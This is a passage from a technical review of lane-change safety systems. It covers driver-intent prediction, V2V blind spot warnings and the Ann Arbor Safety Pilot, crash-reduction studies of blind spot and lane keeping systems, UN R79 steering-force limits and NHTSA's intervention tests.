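The ego vehicle also needs to detect that its driver is about to change lanes. The turn signal is the clearest clue. In the NHTSA example, it comes on about 2.3 seconds before the wheels reach the line. If the driver doesn't signal, sideways movement gives only about 1.3 seconds of warning, and the software needs some of that time to distinguish a lane change from ordinary wandering within the lane.

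Other clues that a driver is about to change lanes may appear earlier. Systems that predict their own driver's manoeuvres have used cameras, GPS and data from the car's internal network, and some track where the driver is looking. A driver who is catching up with a slow truck and repeatedly checks the left mirror is probably preparing to overtake. Software that detects this could assess the gap before the car starts to move sideways.

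In *Design Insights and Comparative Evaluation of a Hardware-Based Cooperative Perception Architecture*, Manzour, Elias and colleagues (2025) tested a related task, predicting another vehicle's lane change from shared data. A golf cart followed a Peugeot along a 40-metre track, with a quarter-scale model car in the lane to the golf cart's left. When the Peugeot braked suddenly, the golf cart's driver had to move left, into the model car's path.

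The prediction worked in four steps:

1. A stereo camera on the golf cart measured the distance to the Peugeot and its speed. A laptop used these to calculate the time to collision.
2. A second laptop, acting as a roadside unit, converted the numbers into categories such as "high risk" and sent them to the model car.
3. A small computer in the model car estimated whether the golf cart would stay in its lane, move left or move right.
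4. If it predicted a move to the left, the model car slowed down to make room.

The prediction uses 12 inputs, including the golf cart's sideways speed and acceleration, its position in the lane, the time to collision with surrounding vehicles, and which lane has the largest gap ahead. The software combines them using Bayes' rule, with probabilities it learned from recorded and simulated traffic.

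Suppose the initial probabilities are 90 percent for staying in the lane and 5 percent each for moving left and moving right. A high risk of hitting the car ahead is ten times as likely before a lane change as when a driver stays in the lane. Detecting such a risk lowers the probability of staying to 47 percent and raises that of each lane change to 26 percent. If the left lane is also clear and a car is close behind on the right, a move to the left becomes most likely.

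The full model was too slow for a small on-board computer, so the researchers calculated its answers in advance for about 212,000 combinations of inputs. The model car then only had to look up the right answer, which took a few millionths of a second.

On datasets of safe lane changes, the model had an F1 score of 95 percent when predicting 2 seconds ahead and 90 percent at 4 seconds. The F1 score combines the share of real lane changes that the model predicts with the share of its predictions that are correct. One of the datasets came from a drone, which had a complete overhead view that cars do not have.

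On the track, the model car began to yield about 4 seconds before the golf cart reached the lane line, and the golf cart moved over without braking sharply. With the prediction switched off, the golf cart's driver had to brake hard. But the golf cart travelled at only 2.5 m/s and the model car at 1.5 m/s. The test shows that the parts can work together, but it doesn't show that the system can predict lane changes in motorway traffic.

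The equipment also had practical problems. Direct Wi-Fi links between the vehicles sometimes dropped as the distance between them increased, so Manzour and colleagues added the roadside unit. The camera's distance estimates became noisy beyond 12 metres. Glare also distorted its images, and the team found that sunset was the best time for testing. When the model car lost its connection, it drifted because it had no instructions to follow.

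When a vehicle transmits its plans, other vehicles do not have to infer them. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) found that vehicles completed substantially more coordinated lane changes on a highway when they shared their intentions than when they predicted each other's paths from current motion. An automated car can send its planned path, but a human driver may not decide until moments before steering and may forget to signal.

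## Warning the driver

When a car predicts that its driver is about to move into an occupied lane, the least intrusive response is to warn the driver. A mistaken warning usually does less harm than mistaken steering or braking. But a warning can prevent a crash only if the driver notices it, believes it and has time to act on it.

### Two levels of alert

A US reference design for V2V warnings, Iteris' *Blind Spot Warning + Lane Change Warning*, has two levels. The driver gets an advisory whenever a vehicle is in the blind zone, even if she has no plan to change lanes. She gets a warning if she starts a lane change and a vehicle travelling the same way is in the zone or soon will be. A system of this kind repeats the following steps as new status messages arrive:

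1. It calculates the sender's sideways distance and decides whether the sender is in the ego vehicle's own lane, the next lane or a lane further over. Only a vehicle in the next lane counts.
2. It checks whether the sender is in the blind zone. If the sender is further back but catching up, the system divides the remaining distance by the closing speed to get the time until it arrives.
3. If the zone is occupied, the system shows a silent visual advisory.
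4. It checks for signs that the driver intends to move that way, such as the turn signal or steering toward the lane line.
5. If it finds one, it escalates to a warning, usually with a sound or vibration. A turn signal in the other direction has no effect.
6. It clears the alert when the other vehicle leaves the zone.

If the ego vehicle has its own radar or cameras, the same design uses them to detect vehicles without radios and to check the radio data.

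Designers disagree about how far back the zone should reach. *Commercial Connected Vehicle Test Procedure Development and Test Results* (Howe, Xu and colleagues, 2016) compared several definitions for cars. A consortium of carmakers ended the zone 20 metres behind the centre of the ego vehicle. A US research programme required warnings for vehicles up to 18 metres behind the rear bumper and allowed advisories up to 35 metres. An international standard set the limit at 30 metres.

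If a warning starts at a fixed distance, the amount of notice it gives depends heavily on how fast the other vehicle is closing. A car closing at 5 mph takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, while one closing at 45 mph takes 1.5 seconds. The V2V equipment that Howe and colleagues tested on trucks therefore lengthened the warning zone when the driver signalled, by the distance the other vehicle would gain in about 5 seconds. This adds 11 metres at a closing speed of 5 mph and 45 metres at 20 mph.

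### How early to warn

A warning is most useful when the driver signals, before the car has moved sideways. In NHTSA's track test, the wheels reach the line about 2.3 seconds after the signal, and the gap shrinks meanwhile. The table applies the simple gap formula, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 3 m/s², and compares the result with the reach of a 5-second warning. It leaves out the few metres of the ordinary blind zone.

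| Closing speed | Gap needed at the lane line | Gap needed when the driver signals | Reach of a 5-second warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 9 m | 21 m | 25 m |
| 10 m/s | 27 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| 20 m/s | 87 m | 133 m | 100 m |
| 30 m/s | 180 m | 249 m | 150 m |

Warning the driver when an approaching car is 5 seconds away is early enough at closing speeds up to about 10 m/s. At 20 m/s, a car 130 metres back when the driver signals will leave too small a gap, but the warning starts 1.5 seconds after the signal, only 0.8 seconds before the wheels reach the line. At 30 m/s, a car 240 metres back when the driver signals would trigger the warning only after the wheels had crossed the line.

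Lengthening the warning time to 8.3 seconds would cover the last row. But at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the driver would get warnings about cars up to 83 metres back, although 50 metres is enough. The extra warnings would be nuisance alerts, which are triggered by real vehicles but don't require the driver to act. Using the gap formula itself as the trigger would avoid much of this problem, because the distance it requires rises faster than the closing speed.

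Even an accurate system can give mostly unnecessary warnings, because dangerous lane changes are rare. If, for example, 2 in every 1,000 signalled lane changes are dangerous, a system that warns of both and also sounds during 2 percent of the safe ones will give about 20 unnecessary warnings. Only one warning in 11 will be useful. If warning earlier raises that 2 percent to 5 percent, only one in 26 will be useful.

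### The Safety Pilot in Ann Arbor

The largest trial covered here is the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, which put radios in about 2,800 cars, trucks and buses in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for a year from August 2012. Nodine, Stevens and colleagues (2015) evaluated the car warnings for the Volpe Center, in *Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*.

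In the trial, 127 people drove cars with built-in V2V warnings for about six months each. Seven of the eight carmakers included a lane-change warning. Another 293 people drove their own cars with add-on devices, which had no lane-change warning. Most of the remaining vehicles only transmitted status messages, so that the test cars would have something to detect. The organisers recruited through local schools and a hospital and chose people whose regular routes overlapped, so the test cars met other equipped vehicles more often than they would have in ordinary traffic with the same number of radios.

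Nodine and colleagues used video to check 242 lane-change warnings. The other vehicle was in the next lane, as it should have been, in 54 percent of them, behind the test car in the same lane in 38 percent, and two lanes over in 8 percent. In about half of the warnings where the other vehicle was in the next lane, the driver had just overtaken it and was pulling away, so roughly a quarter of all the warnings were likely to be useful.

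In 63 percent of the same-lane errors, the driver had signalled for a turn at an intersection, and the system treated the signal as the start of a lane change. A map of intersections or a check on the car's speed could remove some of these alerts. The system also wrongly placed the following car in the next lane, and correcting that requires better positioning.

One carmaker's vehicles gave more than three times as many warnings as any other's. The lowest speed at which they were recorded giving a warning was 6 mph, compared with 20 mph for the other makes, and only 37 percent of their warnings were for a vehicle in the next lane. A low speed threshold helps a driver pulling out of a blocked lane, but in this trial it came with many more false alerts.

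Missed warnings were much rarer. Nodine and colleagues reviewed 1,219 lane-change scenarios and found one in which the system should have warned the driver but did not, because of a satellite positioning error. But the review covered only vehicles with radios. An ordinary car in the blind zone would also have produced no warning, so the driver could not take the lack of a warning to mean that the zone was clear. One participant admitted to forgetting to check the blind spot, and later realised that the system detected only other equipped cars.

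### What the drivers thought

Drivers liked the lane-change warning more than most of the others. Its median rating was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 for both effectiveness and trust, and more than half wanted it in their own car. Only the intersection warning scored as well or better, and only after its developers changed the software to remove most false alerts.

Drivers also believed the lane-change warning was almost never wrong, giving a median rating of 1 on a scale where 1 meant "never". Yet 46 percent of the warnings were for a vehicle that was not in the next lane. Nodine and colleagues suspected that many drivers had not distinguished the warnings from the quieter advisories, and may have been rating the lamp in the mirror. Drivers also had few warnings to judge, since roughly 110 drivers received 242 in total, or about two each in six months.

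Drivers rated the system as a whole less favorably. Thirty-five percent thought it made their driving safer, 22 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Eighteen percent found the warnings distracting. In 13 cases, a false alert visibly startled, irritated or confused a driver or caused an unnecessary reaction, such as braking. All 13 were forward-collision or intersection warnings.

Drivers have also rated on-board blind spot systems highly. The US government's ITS Joint Program Office reports that in an earlier Michigan trial, 108 volunteers drove cars with several kinds of crash warning and found blind spot detection the most useful and satisfying part of the lane-change system. The office also reports that in a separate large field test, about 80 percent of drivers felt that such systems increased safety. People are more likely to leave on a warning they like, but these ratings do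 not measure whether the warning prevents crashes.

### Truck trials

Trucks in the Safety Pilot gave more accurate alerts than cars did. *Independent Evaluation of Heavy-Truck Safety Applications* (Guglielmi, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) found that the other vehicle was in the next lane in 88 percent of alerts from one type of retrofitted device and 71 percent of those from a truck with built-in equipment. The retrofitted device gave only a silent advisory and was not connected to the truck's internal data network, so a turn signal at an intersection could not set it off. This may explain part of its better result.

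No truck driver steered in response to these alerts. That is weak evidence that drivers ignored them, since a driver staying in lane has no reason to steer when an advisory appears. The sample also had only 33 drivers in total, several of whom worked for the university running the trial.

Howe and colleagues then tested the built-in truck equipment on a track, where they could compare its position estimates with those of more accurate instruments. In one series, a truck travelled at 35 mph while a minivan or another truck passed it on the left at 40 mph. The advisory appeared in 36 of 37 runs.

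In the failed run, the V2V equipment placed the passing minivan more than 5.5 metres to the side, beyond the system's apparent limit of about 5.4 metres for the next lane. The reference instruments showed that the minivan was closer. In a run that worked, the V2V and reference measurements of sideways distance still differed by almost a metre at times. A similar error delayed the advisory in another run until the estimated distance fell to 5.4 metres.

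The tests also showed a problem with long vehicles. Without a trailer, the advisory appeared when the passing vehicle was about 5 or 6 metres behind the back of the tractor. With a trailer attached, the system lengthened the zone by the same amount whatever the trailer's length. As a result, the advisory didn't appear until the front of the passing vehicle was about a metre past the rear of a 53-foot trailer, or about 2.5 metres past the rear of two 28-foot trailers. Switching on the turn signal extended the zone beyond the back of the trailer.

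The zone was also shorter on the right than on the left, even though earlier research cited by Howe and colleagues found that truck crashes in which the driver needed the mirrors were more than four times as common on the right.

Testers nearly missed the effect of the turn signal because, in their first procedure, the driver signaled only after the advisory appeared, when the other vehicle was already in the ordinary zone. They later added runs in which the driver turned the signal on before the other vehicle arrived.

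### Why the trials could not measure crashes

The Safety Pilot was far too small to show whether V2V warnings reduce lane-change crashes. Its 127 drivers covered about 740,000 miles in the cars with built-in warnings. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so Wang's total of 503,070 lane-change crashes is about one for every 6 million miles. At that rate, the drivers would have had to drive eight times as far to have one such crash on average.

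Detecting a modest benefit would take far more driving. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 14 percent reduction in lane-change crashes, researchers would need roughly 700 such crashes in a group with the warning and as many in a group without it, which would take more than 4 billion miles of driving per group. The truck trial had no crashes of any kind, and the track tests measured only when alerts appeared. Crash evidence for warnings therefore comes from the much larger number of cars on the road that rely on their own sensors.

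### Crash records of on-board warnings

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, compared cars with optional blind spot warning to the same models without it. She used police-reported crashes from 26 states between 2009 and 2015 and adjusted for differences between the drivers. Cars with the warning had 14 percent fewer lane-change crashes per insured year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 24 percent.

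Lane-change crashes with injuries fell by 23 percent, but IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) notes that the reduction was not statistically significant. Five of the six manufacturers showed a reduction. Cicchino estimated that equally effective systems in every US passenger vehicle would prevent about 50,000 crashes a year. Applying the confidence limits to that estimate gives a range of about 7,000 to 86,000.

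In insurance data covering 380,000 insured vehicle years, Volvo cars with the company's blind spot system did not have significantly fewer lane-change crashes overall than those without it. But they had 31 percent fewer with repair costs above about $1,250, and their average lane-change claim cost 30 percent less. Drivers may have reacted to the warning too late to avoid some crashes but in time to make them less severe. In merging and weaving traffic, the crash rate was higher with the system than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

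A newer insurance study covers Mazda cars from model years 2015 to 2023. Cars with both blind spot warning and rear cross-traffic alert, which detects vehicles approaching from the side as the driver reverses, had nearly 10 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 13 percent fewer for injuries to others. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), the researchers could not separate the effects of the two functions because Mazda sells them together. The figures include claims from all kinds of crashes, and lane changes account for only about 9 percent of police-reported crashes, so much of the benefit probably came from preventing collisions in car parks.

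### The case for longer range

The difference between short-range and long-range warnings is clearest in data from General Motors (GM). *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Production Active Safety* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2019) matched the equipment lists of 3.8 million GM vehicles to police crash reports from ten states. GM funded the work and employed two of its four authors.

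Police reports do not record how far each vehicle had travelled, so the researchers compared lane-change crashes with crashes in which another driver hit the car from behind, which a blind spot warning should not affect. If the warning works, cars with it should have fewer lane-change crashes for each time they are hit from behind than cars without it.

| Equipment | Lane-change crashes | Times hit from behind | Ratio | Compared with no system |
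|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,553 | 13,887 | 0.112 | – |
| Short-range warning | 522 | 4,537 | 0.115 | 3% higher |
| Long-range warning | 561 | 7,034 | 0.080 | 29% lower |

After adjusting for the driver, the vehicle, the road and the weather, Leslie and colleagues estimated that the long-range system reduced lane-change crashes by 26 percent. They estimated a 3 percent reduction for the short-range system, which was not statistically significant. They attributed the difference to the long-range system's greater reach.

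The difference shrank as more data arrived. *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) covered 10.9 million vehicles and 14 states. The newest estimate, from UMTRI (2026), the University of Michigan institute that runs these studies with GM, is based on about 12 million newer vehicles and 18 states.

| GM model years | Reduction with long-range warning | Reduction with short-range warning |
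|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | 26% | 3% (not significant) |
| 2013–2019 | 16% | 9% |
| 2013–2020 | 16% | 7% (not significant) |
| 2020–2024 | 13% | – |

The first three rows overlap because each analysis added vehicles to the previous one. The last row covers mostly different cars. A figure of 13 to 16 percent is now a better guide than 26 percent, and it is close to Cicchino's result for a mix of makes.

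The long-range system still did better in every analysis that compared the two. But GM did not assign the systems to cars at random. It fitted the short-range system, which was an earlier generation, to a different mix of models, so the two groups of cars may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Longer range probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

These results provide much less evidence about radio-based warnings. A long-range sensor detects any vehicle in its view, whereas a V2V warning based on status messages works only if the approaching car has a radio. If one car in ten has one, the warning will miss nine in ten approaching cars, although collective perception messages could cover some of those.

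The sensor also measures the other car's position directly. A V2V system has to compare two satellite positions, and the errors in the truck tests and the Safety Pilot were large enough to assign vehicles to the wrong lane. A radio system with a range of several hundred metres could therefore give more false warnings than a sensor that reaches 60 metres.

The crashes that GM's longer range prevented were probably ones where the sensor had a clear view of the approaching car. Radio's advantage is greatest when something blocks that view, and police reports do not identify those crashes. The GM results also do not show how much a driver would gain from extending an already long range, which matters mainly at high closing speeds.

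### Why warnings fail

If warnings prevent about 14 percent of lane-change crashes, roughly six in seven still happen. Better detection could prevent some of these, but in others the system may have detected the other car and the driver changed lanes anyway.

A driver may not notice the alert. A lamp in the door mirror helps a driver who checks the mirror, but it does little for one who changes lanes without looking. If that driver also fails to signal, many systems give no warning beyond the lamp. In the Safety Pilot, some warnings appeared on a screen in the centre of the dashboard, and drivers complained that they had to look away from the road or that the display vanished before they could read it. One truck driver thought that looking down at the screen cancelled out the safety benefit.

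Drivers can also notice a warning without knowing what it means. Fewer than half of the car drivers in the Safety Pilot found it easy to tell the different warnings apart, and one described every alarm as the same loud chime. About two-thirds of the forward-collision alerts in the trial were false, so a driver who hears the same chime for a car in the blind zone may assume it is another false alarm. The ITS Joint Program Office recommends prioritizing one warning when several go off together, and adjusting alerts at places where a driver repeatedly ignores them.

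Other warnings come too late. According to FleetOwner's *Reality check for vehicle safety systems*, on-board blind spot systems had difficulty detecting fast-moving vehicles, and their alerts often left no time for evasive action. The systems also detected motorcycles 26 percent later than cars. A car could detect a motorcycle earlier if the motorcycle had a radio, but the driver would still need time to react. If she does not signal and the system takes half a second to recognise the lane change, she has about 0.8 seconds to notice the warning and steer back before crossing the line.

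Finally, drivers switch warnings off. Most of the evidence concerns lane departure warning, which alerts a driver who drifts over a line. Leslie and colleagues cite data from GM cars showing that drivers often turned it off, more often when it beeped than when it vibrated the seat. Drivers may be more likely to leave blind spot warnings on, since a silent lamp is less irritating and drivers rate these warnings highly. Police reports do not show whether the system was on, so the crash studies count a car with its warning switched off as equipped. Their estimates therefore reflect how people actually used the warnings, and probably understate how well the systems would work if every driver left them on.

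## Steering or braking against the driver

A driver who misses or ignores a warning keeps moving toward the occupied lane. Blind spot intervention then has about a second to turn the car back, and the driver can resist it.

### How the car turns itself back

Volvo sells a system that can steer the car. According to Volvo Cars' *Steering assistance during collision risks from behind*, it does so when the car begins to veer out of its lane while another vehicle is in the blind zone or approaching rapidly in the next lane. It can also steer when the driver signals and changes lanes on purpose without noticing the other vehicle. The door mirror lights flash while the system steers, even if the driver has switched off the ordinary blind spot warning, and a message then appears on the instrument panel.

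Unlike lane keeping assistance, this system intervenes even when the driver has signaled. Lane keeping steers a car back when it drifts over a line, but it usually stops steering when the driver signals, since the signal suggests that she means to leave the lane. A blind spot system that did the same would not help a driver who signals correctly but doesn't see the other car.

Most new cars have electric power steering, in which a motor adds to the driver's effort. To intervene, the software commands the motor to turn the front wheels away from the other vehicle, and the driver feels the steering wheel pull the same way. The correction has to cancel the car's sideways speed, then bring the car back into its lane without overshooting toward the far side.

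A car can also turn without steering by braking only the wheels on one side, because the drag swings its nose toward that side. Suppose a 1,600 kg car with another vehicle on its left applies 2,000 newtons of braking force to its right-hand wheels, which are 0.8 metres from its centreline. That produces a turning moment of 2,000 × 0.8 = 1,600 newton-metres to the right. The driver can cancel it by steering left. If the front axle is 1.3 metres ahead of the car's centre of gravity, cancelling it takes about 1,200 newtons of sideways force from the front tyres, well within their grip on a dry road.

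One-sided braking also slows the car, in this example by 1.25 metres per second every second. Half a second of braking reduces its speed by about 0.6 m/s, which makes little difference to a vehicle alongside. A vehicle approaching from behind will close the gap slightly faster.

Mercedes-Benz's Active Blind Spot Assist can brake to correct the car's course at speeds between about 30 and 200 km/h. A red lamp flashes in the mirror and a tone sounds at the same time. According to Mercedes-Benz, two rear-facing radars monitor up to 40 metres behind the car and 3 metres to each side. The company cautions that the system may neither warn nor intervene when another vehicle approaches at a very different speed. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a vehicle closes those 40 metres in 2 seconds.

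Volvo's system works only between 60 and 140 km/h, on roads with clearly visible lane markings. So neither system would help a driver pulling out of an almost stationary lane into fast traffic, which is where Avedisov's simulated cars missed the most danger.

### The time available

Two cars that are each 1.9 metres wide and centred in adjacent 3.6-metre lanes are 1.7 metres apart. If one drifts toward the other at 0.7 m/s, the sideways speed in NHTSA's track tests, it reaches the lane line after 0.85 metres, or 1.2 seconds, and touches the other car 1.2 seconds later.

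The intervention has to begin earlier than that, because the car keeps moving sideways while the correction takes effect. If the correction reduces a sideways speed v at a rate a, the car moves another v²/2a before it stops drifting. The latest moment to begin, measured from the start of the drift, is:

- latest start = (1.7 − v²/2a) / v

The table uses a correction of 2 m/s² and adds two faster lane changes.

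| Sideways speed | Reaches the line | Touches the other car | Time left at the line to begin correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 1.2 s | 2.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.9 s | 1.7 s | 0.6 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.1 s | 0.2 s |

If a system warned the driver at the lane line and gave her one second to respond, it would have to start steering as soon as that second ended even in the slowest case, and in faster cases it would be too late. The warning and the intervention may therefore have to begin almost together, unless the driver signalled and the system could warn her earlier.

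Starting earlier gives the car more room but makes mistakes more likely. Before the wheels reach the line, a driver who is leaving the lane may move much like one who has drifted toward its edge and is about to correct. If the software waits another 0.3 seconds to tell them apart, it uses almost a third of the time in the first row and exceeds the time in the last row.

These calculations assume that the other car is already alongside. In NHTSA's 65 mph warning test, the faster car would still be about 13 metres behind when the slower one had moved 1.7 metres sideways, and would reach it 1.5 seconds later unless the faster car's driver braked. A system that reacts only to vehicles alongside would not intervene. A system that also checks the gap behind could, but it would intervene too often if it used the UN gap formula.

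### The limit on steering force

UN Regulation No. 79 limits how hard a car may steer against its driver. Its rules that took effect in October 2018 cover an emergency steering function, which steers briefly to avoid a collision or make it less severe. One use they list is when the driver has started to move toward a lane with another vehicle in it, so the regulation expressly allows a car to oppose a deliberate manoeuvre.

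The system must meet several conditions:

- It may start to steer only if it detects a risk of collision.
- It must alert the driver with a light and either a sound or a vibration, no later than the moment it starts to steer.
- It must not steer the car off the road or into another road user.
- It must not steer the car across a lane line, except to return it to its original lane after a drift or a lane change.
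- If there is no line on one side, it may intervene once and may not move the car more than 0.75 metres that way.
- The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons.

Fifty newtons is about the weight of a 5 kg bag. That force on the rim of a steering wheel with a 19-centimetre radius produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres, which is more than ordinary motorway steering needs but well within most drivers' strength. Fifty newtons is the maximum, so a carmaker can choose a gentler system.

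An older text of the United Nations regulation explains that the driver can override any steering assistance by a deliberate action because she may need, for example, to avoid an unforeseen object in the road.

Under the force limit, whether the car can steer a driver back depends on how firmly she holds the wheel, not on whether she has seen the other car. A driver who drifts while reading a message probably has a loose grip, so the car can steer her back. A driver who has checked the mirror, judged the lane empty and begun to turn may well push through the resistance. If a van hid the approaching car from her, radio data could help her, but she also has the strongest reason to think the intervention is a mistake.

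For approval, the manufacturer must explain how the system detects a collision risk and show what equipment on the vehicle monitors the surroundings. These provisions do not mention data from other vehicles. A system that steered in response to a radio message would still have to monitor the driving environment whenever the function was active.

The conditions above come from the 03 series of amendments. Regulators have since added a 04 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026) lists a January 2026 proposal to clarify the conditions under which testers measure steering effort after a failure. The US does not apply the regulation.

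### NHTSA's intervention tests

In the US, NHTSA's voluntary test programme is the closest thing to a common standard. It includes 12 intervention tests, which cover three scenarios, each run with the test car moving left and right and with its turn signal on and off. The test car travels at 45 mph in every test.

| Scenario | Other car's speed | Other car's position | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
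| Constant gap | 45 mph | Next lane | No contact, and no departure on the far side of the lane |
| Closing gap | 50 mph | Next lane, approaching from behind | No contact, and no departure on the far side of the lane |
| False positive | 45 mph | Two lanes away | No intervention |

A robot steers the test car along a gentle curve with a radius of 800 metres toward the next lane. As the car leaves the curve, the robot releases the steering wheel, and the car drifts toward the lane line at 0.6 to 0.8 m/s. The other car is a soft dummy, so a collision does not damage either one. Testers switch off adaptive cruise control, lane centring and lane keeping wherever the car allows it, to reduce the chance that the car passes because of another system. NHTSA runs each of the 12 tests once, and a car has to pass them all.

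Because the robot lets go of the wheel, the tests show whether the car can turn itself back when nothing holds the wheel. They do not show what happens when a driver resists or holds the wheel firmly out of habit, or whether a startled driver would add her own steering to the car's and send it across the far side of the lane. Those reactions could change the outcome in the second or so the system has.

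The closing speed in NHTSA's intervention tests is also low. The other car is only 5 mph faster than the car being tested, compared with up to 20 mph in the warning tests, so it gains 2.2 metres per second. A short-range sensor can therefore be enough to pass, and a checkmark for intervention is not evidence that the car can handle a vehicle approaching at high speed.

The four false-positive runs are a useful basic check, since a system that cannot tell the next lane from the one beyond it should fail them. But they cannot show that false interventions are rare. A system with a 50 percent chance of intervening wrongly in each run would still pass all four about 6 percent of the time, assuming the runs were independent. The runs also don't include ghost vehicles, worn lane markings or a satellite positioning error.

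### From postponement to the first results

NHTSA postponed these tests from model year 2026 to 2027 after the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers and suppliers, requested a delay in April 2025. The group argued that the schedule left too little time to redesign cars and buy test equipment, and that unresolved technical questions could force companies to repeat expensive tests. It also objected that pass-or-fail results would not let buyers compare different levels of performance.

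NHTSA said it would use the extra year to run the procedures on model year 2025 cars and fix any errors or ambiguities, but it defended pass-or-fail results. When it began to recommend forward collision warning in 2011, about 6 percent of vehicles had a system that met its criteria, and by 2023, 92 percent did. Automatic braking that met the criteria rose from under 5 percent of vehicles in 2017 to over 80 percent in model year 2023. Carmakers had other reasons to add both features, so these increases don't show how much the programme contributed.

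The 2026 Tesla Model Y was the first vehicle to pass all four newly added groups of tests, including the one for blind spot intervention. The result applies only to cars built on or after November 12, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*, from May 2026. By September, the evaluations for model year 2027 included blind spot intervention, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*.

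The tests have begun, but passing them does not affect a car's star rating, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*. NHTSA also plans a separate rating for crash avoidance technology, which it scheduled in 2024 for late 2027. In August 2026 it proposed to delay that rating by a year, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), and it took comments until October 16.

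### The Fraunhofer prototype

The interventions described so far can work with only the car's own sensors. In 2014, V2V systems could detect distant cars but only informed the driver. Sawade, Schäufele and colleagues (2014) combined intervention with V2V detection in *A cooperative active blind spot assistant*, a project at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS funded by the European Commission.

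The prototype builds on a conventional blind spot assistant that already intervenes when its own sensors detect a vehicle. It combines those detections with information from other cars, sent in messages that follow ETSI's standards. The system can therefore take into account a car that is too far away for the sensors but has a radio. If no message arrives, the conventional function still works.

Sawade and colleagues tested the system in simulations and with real vehicles. They found that its longer range let it prevent accidents over a significantly wider span of vehicle speeds than a conventional blind spot assistant could.

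The simple gap formula shows why range has this effect. Solving it for the closing speed, with a range of D, gives:

- highest closing speed = b × [√(t² + 2D/b) − t]

With a reaction time t of 1 second and braking b of 3 m/s², a range of 40 metres is enough for closing speeds up to about 13 m/s (46 km/h). A range of 150 metres raises the limit to about 27 m/s (98 km/h). These figures illustrate the principle and are not results from the prototype. They also assume that the approaching driver can brake in time if the ego vehicle moves over. A system that intervened only when the gap was shorter than the formula requires would therefore allow every lane change that is safe by the formula.

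Sawade and colleagues observed no negative effects when few vehicles had radios, because the prototype builds on a function that works without them. This argument is sound for missing messages but does not cover wrong ones. If a single connected car's messages place it in the wrong lane, they can cause a false intervention, even when few other vehicles have radios.

Such errors were common in the Safety Pilot, where nearly half of the lane-change warnings that evaluators checked were for a vehicle that was not in the next lane. If those cars had steered whenever they warned, each of these errors would have caused a false intervention. A minimum speed such as Volvo's 60 km/h would prevent some false interventions triggered by turn signals at intersections, but would not correct a two-metre error in satellite position.

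Requiring the car's own sensors to confirm every radio report would prevent many false interventions, but the car could not then act on vehicles reported only by radio. Radio reports could still speed up confirmation. If a message reported a fast car 100 metres back, the software could search for it in that direction and need less evidence once the radar picked it up. A vehicle hidden behind a van would remain unconfirmed until it came into view.

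Later research has tended toward helping drivers instead of overriding them. In *Cooperative Lane Change Assistant*, Kelsch, Dziennus and Köster (2015) treated a lane change as a cooperative task for the driver, the car's automation and the surrounding traffic. The golf cart experiment by Manzour and colleagues went further in that direction: the other vehicle slowed down and the driver completed the lane change. Volvo sells production cars that exchange hazard alerts by radio, but it does not mention radio data in its description of the automatic steering function.

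### Crash evidence for automatic steering

The largest studies of automatic steering concern lane keeping, which differs from blind spot intervention in several ways.

| | Lane keeping assistance | Blind spot intervention |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The car drifts toward or over a lane line | The car moves toward a lane with another vehicle in it or approaching |
| Other vehicle needed | No | Yes |
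| When the driver signals | Usually stops steering | Can still act in some cars |
| Main crash type | Running off the road or drifting into another lane | Lane-change collision |

PARTS, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, lets carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. For its 2025 studies, nine carmakers supplied equipment lists for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The non-profit MITRE matched these to police-reported crashes in 16 states and found 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes, 2.1 million of them in crashes relevant to the features studied.

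The first report, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025), found that systems that steer reduced single-vehicle crashes in which a car left the road. The effect was small and varied with the speed limit. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), published in November, added results by severity:

| Equipment | All road-departure crashes | With moderate or worse injury |
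|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning only | No significant reduction | No significant reduction |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% fewer | 9.2% fewer |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% fewer | 10.6% fewer |

Reductions were larger for injury crashes, but the differences between severity levels were not statistically significant. Newer cars did not do significantly better than older ones. By comparison, automatic emergency braking led to 49 percent fewer crashes in which a car ran into the vehicle ahead, and newer generations of the system worked better.

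These results favour steering over warning alone when a car is drifting off the road, perhaps because some of these drivers are asleep, distracted or ill and do not respond to an alert. A driver changing lanes is usually awake and has a reason to turn, so steering may not have the same advantage there.

The studies provide no direct evidence about blind spot intervention. PARTS left out sideswipes, in which the sides of two vehicles touch, because it could not tell which vehicle had left its lane. As in the studies of warnings, cars with the system switched off counted as equipped.

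Insurance data are less favourable to lane keeping. Consumer Reports describes an IIHS analysis of claims for BMW cars from model years 2013 to 2017. Cars with forward collision warning, lane departure warning and automatic emergency braking had 5 percent fewer collision claims, 11 percent fewer property damage claims and 16 percent fewer bodily injury claims. Claims were lower still with a more advanced version of the package, but adding lane keeping brought no further reduction.

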